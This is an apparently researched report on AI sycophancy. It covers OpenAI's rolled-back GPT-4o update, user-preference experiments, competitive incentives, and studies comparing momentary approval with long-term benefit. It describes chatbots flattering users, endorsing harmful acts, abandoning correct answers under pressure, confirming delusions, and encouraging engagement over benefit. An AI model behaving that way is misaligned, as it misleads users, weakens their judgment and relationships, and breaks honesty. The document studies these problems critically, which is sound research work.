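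Seven months after user feedback had helped spoil an update, OpenAI's chief executive was asking staff to make more use of such feedback. The company says it has adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances them against expert review and safety systems. This is a real change from April, when nothing in the release process measured sycophancy. But the company still had the same incentive to rely on user signals, because it was losing ground and knew they could raise daily use.

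The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that in early 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month. Because OpenAI had also released new models, we can't tell from this recovery what the user signals contributed.

In March 2026, according to TechRound, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing," such as answers that hinted at a surprising fact without giving it. This is another habit that encourages people to keep talking. Training on user reactions could produce it, but a model could also learn it from the many web articles written that way.

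### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

The percentage somewhat understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it and paying users had to pick it over the default. But OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers that month, so although GPT-4o inspired great devotion, 100,000 users would still be only 0.2 percent of those who could choose it.

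Users campaigned hard to save GPT-4o. During a live podcast with Altman, the hosts received thousands of messages about it. The model remained available through the API, the service that lets outside developers use OpenAI's models, and some users tried to build copies by training replacements on its answers.

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some of what people liked about GPT-4o therefore reached far more users than were still using it. This need not be bad for them, since a model can be warm without being sycophantic. The settings also let people get warmth without switching models, though users can't see whether the friendly setting makes the model agree with them more often.

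### Do return visits show usefulness?

OpenAI denies that it designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

Return rates can reflect how much ChatGPT helps people. A woman who spends three minutes getting her lab results explained, and returns a week later with a question about her lease, adds to weekly retention but very little to time spent. If ChatGPT had misread the results, she might not have returned. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, which people are more likely to keep if the product helps them.

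HH is the best evidence against relying on daily return rates. Its rate was notably high among candidates that had all done well on the same intelligence tests, but OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. Return visits had risen along with a quality the company did not want.

GPT-5 is a less clear case. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but Turley said it wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI could answer that GPT-5 was less useful for some purposes, and some users said they needed GPT-4o for creative work. Users may therefore have been less drawn to GPT-5 because it was less useful, because it flattered them less, or both.

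Daily return is also a weak measure because people don't need every kind of help daily. Someone who gets good advice on a tax form may not need to come back for months, while someone who wants reassurance every evening counts as a success every day. In a study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more.

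OpenAI could test its claim with two experiments, one comparing versions that are equally sycophantic but differ in how well they solve people's problems, and the other comparing versions that solve problems equally well but differ in sycophancy. If return visits rose with problem-solving but not with sycophancy, they would be a good proxy for usefulness. HH suggests that they would rise with sycophancy too.

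In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem by promising to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. Asking users months later would catch advice they had come to regret, but it would miss false beliefs they were still happy to hold.

### Release rules and sycophancy tests in late 2026

After the HH episode, OpenAI changed its release rules. It promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (confidently making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. Under these rules, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH, but executives still decide whether an objection is serious enough. In December 2025 they overruled employees who wanted more time to improve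 GPT-5.2, though those employees were not reported to be worried about sycophancy.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should act. OpenAI reorganized it around five values on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." Under the new text, the model should consider what a user might think on reflection, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The older Spec also discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH, so the Spec's effect depends heavily on the tests used to enforce it.

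Those tests have become much broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a major model in September, covers mental health conversations with simulated users, errors in cases that real users had flagged, and deception during coding. The October report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes MentalHealthBench. But no section on safety, health, hallucinations or alignment in the Astra report has "sycophancy" in its title. OpenAI may measure it under another heading or keep the results internal. Either way, outsiders can't easily track sycophancy from one model to the next the way they could from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

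Users still disagree about how much ChatGPT flatters them. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints in September 2026 that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter ran five tests and had a different impression. Five informal tests can't settle the question, but OpenAI could help settle it by publishing the rate of sycophantic answers for every new model, measured the same way each time.

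## Whether users prefer flattering AI

HH was one release by one company, but the reasons it won could apply to any AI product. Researchers who expect flattery to spread rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users prefer sycophantic answers.
2. People use an AI more if they prefer its answers.
3. Companies build and release the versions that people use more.
4. Therefore, AI products become more and more sycophantic.

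Users who prefer sycophantic answers might still like only a moderate amount of flattery and dislike anything beyond it. Sycophancy would then rise to that amount and stop. It would keep rising only if users always wanted more than they were getting.

### Validation compared with criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the best-known evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers. The study first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The test material included 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong.

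The headline result was that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure for the advice requests, 48 percent, in the same form. Both figures are differences in percentage points, though most readers will take them as relative increases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the underlying rates in a preprint with the same title as the paper. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user in 39 percent of cases and the models in 77 to 94 percent, with an average of about 87 percent. The gap is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. No relative figure can be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero by design. The overall 49 matches the average of the results for advice (48), Reddit posts (51)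 and harmful acts (47), although the 47 is the models' own rate, with no human rate subtracted.

These rates leave out most of the answers, which did not clearly take a side. Across all answers to the advice requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user 25 percent of the time on average, and humans did so 12 percent of the time. The models still endorsed the user about twice as often, but the gap is only 13 percentage points.

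Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the crowd that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. People who got the sycophantic answers felt 25 to 62 percent more in the right and were 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13 percent higher.

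In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," though politely. They also chose conflicts in which either side might have a good case, so some people may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it was fairer to them. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often read neutral answers as approval. The experiment shows that people prefer an AI that says they were right to one that says they were wrong. Because it had no group that went without AI, it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to apologize than they would have been without any advice.

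The result still applies to real products. Given the same conversations, ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot, which had instructions to take the user's side.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in October in Computers in Human Behavior. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behavior. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, and were more eager to use it again. Those given the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and their replies were longer and more developed. Lee gives no effect sizes, so the strength of the preference is unclear from this account.

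The default chatbot had about the same effects as the one instructed to validate people. This suggests that ordinary models already validate people about as much, and that the instruction adds little to their appeal.

### More flattery than the default

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot flatters people more than ordinary products do. They had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest some money, how much tax a household owes and how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after a conversation of about three minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

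The baseline chatbot had a system prompt that imitated the style of consumer products. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Even the baseline was sycophantic. It tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning.

One might expect such a chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, and 82 percent of them predicted exactly that. To check, the two economists compared people who leaned toward a higher choice, such as sharing more money, with people who leaned toward a lower one:

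effect on polarization = change among those leaning high − change among those leaning low

The economists measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices varied without AI. The baseline chatbot lowered choices by 0.113 among people who leaned high and raised them by 0.103 among people who leaned low, so it narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.216. Without AI the gap was 1.03, so the conversations closed about a fifth of it. The effect was smaller, at 0.13, when the economists used people's confidence in their choices, rather than the choices themselves, for three either-or tasks.

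Analyzed task by task, the chatbot clearly made people's choices more similar in ten tasks and may have made them less similar in one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. A likely reason for the greater similarity is that 38 percent of the chatbot's arguments still went against the person's leaning, and some of these were probably new to that person. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

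In the more sycophantic version, however, 77 percent of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and the pull toward the middle fell nearly to zero (0.03). This version also left people more certain of their decisions than the baseline did, although it seems to have reduced their errors less. But it didn't make choices more polarized than they were without AI.

Participants also liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less than the baseline. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be chance. The differences are tiny, but if users had an unlimited appetite for flattery, they should have preferred the more flattering chatbot.

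In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, released in November, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. A simulated user repeatedly argued with each version for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version's final answers were correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default, 45 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. Without such pressure, all four did about equally well on ordinary test questions.

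The researchers then had 200 people each use one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. The accurate version scored 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust, all on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default on any of these.

Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The accurate version led them to add the most text, but the final emails were about equally good with all four. Using a more flattering assistant therefore didn't measurably worsen the emails on this simple task.

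Participants in the policy discussions did not see which version made more factual errors, so the study does not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed. Users may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed, and a warmer version that was just as firm about the facts might have done better.

### Comparing the experiments

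The four experiments on whether people prefer sycophantic AI seem much less contradictory when we consider which versions people were comparing.

| Experiment | Topic | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | A conflict of the user's own | Instructed to disapprove | Instructed to approve, about like commercial models | The approving version |
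| Hall and Hart | A relationship problem | Instructed to challenge | Default, or instructed to validate | The validating version, with the default close to it |
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Policy questions | Instructed to put accuracy first | Default, or instructed to flatter | The default and flattering versions, about equally |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic decisions | Like a consumer product | Instructed to build confidence | The less sycophantic version, very slightly |

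Making an AI more critical than ordinary products lowered users' approval, but making it more flattering than those products did not raise it. This pattern held across quite different topics, which makes it more convincing than the result of any one experiment.

The results on harm are harder to reconcile because the topics and measures differ as well. Someone deciding how much to save has little pride at stake and can take a counterargument as useful information, while someone who has hurt a friend may want to hear that it was not their fault. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more damage in matters close to a person's identity or ego. They also compared the choices of people who used AI with those of people who did not, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared people's willingness to apologize with that of a group whose AI had criticized them. An ordinary chatbot could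 therefore improve people's tax estimates and still make them less willing to apologize.

Politics seems to lie somewhere in between. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. The comparison group in the first experiment talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Conlon and Schwardmann write that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, while versions instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

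Rathje and colleagues also tested the effects of validating language and one-sided facts separately. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If this holds for other topics, a company could keep much of what users enjoy and still give them both sides of an argument.

### The preferred level of sycophancy

A simple explanation for these results is that users like an AI most at a certain level of sycophancy, which economists would call a bliss point. Competition would then raise sycophancy in products below that level and lower it in products above it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the bliss point.

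However, competition stops at the level users like most, which may not be the level that is best for them. Suppose we could measure sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100, and that users like an AI most at 60 but would benefit most from one at 40. Suppose also that appeal and benefit both fall with the square of the distance from their best points. For an AI at level s:

appeal lost = (s − 60)² / 100

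benefit lost = (s − 40)² / 100

Companies competing on appeal settle at a sycophancy level of 60, where the loss of appeal is 0 and the loss of benefit is 4. Sycophancy then stops growing, but users still get more of it than is good for them, so a flat trend is not evidence that the level is harmless.

The example also shows that a company can make a small reduction with little loss of appeal. At 55, it would lose only 0.25 of appeal, while its users would gain 1.75 of benefit. At 40, it would lose 4 of appeal. The first loss is so small because any smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. But a rival that stayed at 60 would still be slightly more appealing, so competition alone would not bring about even the small reduction.

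Real curves may be flatter above the default level of sycophancy than below it. When Conlon and Schwardmann raised the share of supporting arguments by 15 percentage points, usefulness fell by only 0.07 points, which suggests that the curve is quite flat above the default. Below the default, the accurate version in Naveed and Fain's study scored between half a point and a point lower. None of the four experiments tested a version that was only slightly less sycophantic than the default, so we don't know how much a modest cut would lower ratings.

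Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments reduced the pull toward the middle by about 0.011 standard deviations. As a rough estimate, if the same trend continued below the baseline's 62 percent, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of arguments for and against would pull choices toward the middle by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with the baseline's 0.22. In this experiment, more moderate choices went along with smaller errors, though they are not always better.

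The preferred level of flattery also differs between people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users were tired of answers that opened with praise for their question, and a few tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas to see if it would object. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and said it helped them. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, but their posts show that no single level can suit everyone. A company could offer these groups different personas, so people who want a lot of validation could get more of it than the average user would choose.

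Preferences might also change if people recognized sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, 7 percent of those who used the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 percent who said this about the critical one. Many users may think they are choosing a fair adviser.

### From liking to use and supply

Most of the evidence that people use the AI they prefer comes from what they say they will do. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants chose a future chatbot, but the choice had real consequences for only a randomly selected 1 percent of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also observed people choosing an AI, and 54.6 percent picked a sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how much people talked with each version. People averaged 3.6 exchanges per discussion with the accurate version and 3.3 with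 the strongly sycophantic one, although people in a paid study may keep talking for reasons other than preference. The best evidence from ordinary use is still OpenAI's A/B test, in which people returned more often to HH.

Other qualities can matter much more to users than flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points, over three times the effect of extra sycophancy. Flattery probably decides which product users prefer mainly when the products are otherwise similar, as the versions a company is choosing between often are.

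People also choose when to ask an AI. Participants were more eager to consult it about complex problems and problems with a correct answer than about moral ones. They consulted it more often on tasks where they later found it useful, and there was no sign that they sought it out where it would make their choices more extreme. If anything, it moved the choices of those who used AI at least once a week further toward the middle. But many people do bring personal matters to chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

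If the whole argument were right, newer models would be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward, but too weak to distinguish from chance. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the version participants liked less.

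This is good evidence against a rapid rise, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without public pressure, since companies have worked to reduce sycophancy after episodes like the GPT-4o update. The economists also gave every model a system prompt they had written and looked only at its first answer, so the test mostly leaves out the effects of each company's instructions, memory and long conversations. As in the worked example, we would also expect a steady level if companies had already reached the amount of flattery that users like best.

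### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers often measure different things, though all these comparisons assume they measure the same one. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word "sycophancy" applied to behavior as different as giving in to a false claim, praising the user's intelligence and holding back criticism. Of these papers, 44 studied models that openly give in on matters of fact, while only one studied models that quietly lower their standards for a user without praising them.

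Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The experts disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophantic. Most included slanted support for a user's opinion, even when it was subtle, but they were divided about softened feedback and a comforting tone, which some users want and which can be ordinary tact.

How sycophancy is defined can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point to SycEval, which measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user disputes it. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on that test but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model validates people who ask for advice.

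Naveed and Fain found a similar split. Their mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94 percent of answers. But when the researchers described the same conflict from each side in turn, the strongly sycophantic version told both parties they were in the right 63 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the mild one.

Whether GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o depends on the measure. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by more than half. When Cheng and colleagues tested requests for advice, both models endorsed the user in 91 percent of the answers that took a clear side. But GPT-5 took sides far more often, so its explicit endorsements rose from 19 to 39 percent of all answers. On statements about harmful acts, that share fell from 15 to 4 percent. Part of the disagreement with OpenAI's result may come from testing different versions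 of GPT-4o, since Cheng and colleagues used one from November 2024. But that can't explain why their own three results differ, because all three compare the same two models.

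## The gap between ratings in the moment and long-term benefit

Competition pushes AI products toward what users like best, which is good for users only if they like what benefits them. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. This works well for a sandwich, which the buyer can judge within minutes, but is much less reliable for advice.

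Ratings in the moment can differ from long-term benefit because some consequences appear only later. A man whose chatbot agrees that he can skip physiotherapy feels relieved that afternoon and learns a year later that his knee hasn't healed properly. People can also misjudge quality. Someone who can't understand a contract can't tell a sound summary from a confident, wrong one, and may give both a thumbs-up. And people sometimes know what is good for them and do something else, such as chatting until two in the morning after deciding to sleep. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve these problems, because people who rate too early, or under the same false impression, tend to err in the same direction.

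### A model of impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the conflict between impulse and reflection. They had social media in mind, but the model fits anything people use one item at a time, including a chatbot, where an item is one exchange. It splits the user into two decision makers. The impulsive "system 1" continues whenever the current item appeals to it. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, but it can end a session only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1.

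Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still has a use for the app.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still has a use for another.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

On average, system 2 has a use for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The person would then rather leave, but impulse keeps them for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives:

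expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user benefits from five exchanges with a chatbot, gaining 0.6 from each, or 3 in total. The company then makes the chatbot end its answers with teasing questions, which raise p and change nothing else.

| Chance of an impulse to continue (p) | Exchanges per session | Net benefit to the user |
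|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

With p at 0.8, a session would last nine exchanges and leave the user worse off by 1, so system 2 stops opening the app. As p rises, the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net benefit reaches zero.

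Better answers could also have lengthened the session from five exchanges to six. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.833, sessions average six exchanges and the net benefit rises to 3.6. An A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish this improvement from the teasing questions, which cut the benefit to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in their model wants only to make users happy and goes wrong by treating their behavior as their preference.

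Appealing to impulse can also help users, since a funnier chatbot may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If the value of each exchange in the example rises by 0.8 times p, the net benefit peaks at 4, when p is 0.5 and sessions last six exchanges. Engagement keeps growing until sessions last about 11.5 exchanges, by which point the benefit has fallen back to zero. A company that pursues engagement would therefore help its users at first and then gradually undo the gain.

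The model lends some support to OpenAI's practice of tracking return visits instead of time spent, because system 2 decides whether to return. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit. In the table, users come back just as reliably for a net benefit of 1 as for a net benefit of 3. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. If they overestimate the gain, they can keep returning even when the visits leave them worse off.

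### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programming is a useful test of whether people can judge how much AI helps them, because researchers can time the work. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers thought it had made them roughly 20 percent faster.

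The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI made the returning developers an estimated 18 percent faster and the new ones 4 percent faster, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

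This refusal is a revealed preference, but it is hard to interpret. Developers might have insisted on using AI because it saved them time or because, like the first group, they wrongly believed it did. Data from the second trial suggest that their impressions were at least partly right. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI sped developers up by 12 percent on tasks where they had predicted a large gain, compared with 6 percent overall. Developers may therefore know fairly well where AI helps them but misjudge how much.

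Speed is also an imperfect proxy for benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgments. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

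The pattern extends beyond METR. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that perceived effects on productivity were more positive than objectively measured ones. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, notes that self-reports are nevertheless the most common evidence in the field. A manager who buys coding tools based on staff surveys is therefore likely to expect too much from the tools.

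### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Timing can't measure the benefit of advice about a marriage, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm instead. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team had Claude models classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

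They looked for "disempowerment potential," meaning that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

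Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Some conversations contained evidence that the potential harm had occurred. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message the AI had written and then saying "it wasn't me." This fits the idea that people mark an AI down only for harm they notice. But the method exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers often identified the second group by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

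Volunteered feedback has other weaknesses. A rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked. We also don't know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who regrets the advice a month later may never go back to the conversation to say so.

The mix of people who give ratings can also change. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude's behavior caused this. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 from troubling conversations. If a better model eliminates 500 complaints about ordinary mistakes, the same 50 make up 10 percent of the ratings instead of 5 percent.

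Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the scoring model to pick the best. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so a reward signal like this one probably wouldn't amplify or remove the problem.

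### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers can observe delayed effects by following the same people over time. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in an early trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

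Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, though they may have been struggling already. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used AI, so the change could have come from the season rather than the chatbot. The most engaging design was not clearly the most harmful. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with an expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text, but at equal amounts of use, expressive voice users were less dependent than text users. That advantage faded among heavier users.

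Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's character much more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking," which meant joking, confiding in the user and claiming to have feelings. Each of 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

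In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the cold ones. Overall, people found both equally helpful. A company that compared these versions on the first day would have overestimated their lasting difference in appeal almost threefold.

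Measuring return visits might not correct this error. As the weeks passed, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Those versions also strengthened people's intention to seek AI companionship. Users could therefore keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health. Sharma and colleagues cite another trial of repeated use, by Luettgau and colleagues, which also found no lasting improvement in well-being.

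*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and others used no AI. The neutral version adds a comparison missing from the work of Cheng and colleagues, who compared only approval with disapproval.

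People who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, even though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. The neutral group rated feeling understood by other humans 0.56 points higher than feeling understood by the AI, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points.

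The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs replication. The conversations also centered on questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm. Still, thumbs-up ratings after each conversation would have favored the less beneficial behavior.

In another of the studies, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. A small majority picked the sycophantic version, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, while those who picked the challenging version more often called its advice objective. Many people apparently chose comfort without being fooled about the quality of the advice. But after three exchanges, they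 couldn't have known how weeks of it might affect their view of their friends.

People can also underestimate how much AI will help them. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and that it helped more than they had expected. Loneliness also declined in the control group, but on most days it was lower among people who had just used the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness right after each session, so the result is compatible with the lack of lasting benefit in the longer trials.

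### Asking for ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings once people know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with simulated outcomes, so that they could train a chatbot without waiting months or letting real people come to harm. Their main example is a shopping assistant, and the procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated shopper who needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot has the specifications, but the shopper doesn't.
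2. The shopper buys one of the televisions or none.
3. Another AI model simulates what happens next, so a buyer learns whether the television has the feature.
4. A simulated evaluator compares two such episodes, knowing the outcomes, and picks the one with better service.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence the guess. Liang and colleagues give a score of −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. If the purchase has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any option with that feature divided by the price paid, so the best score is 1.

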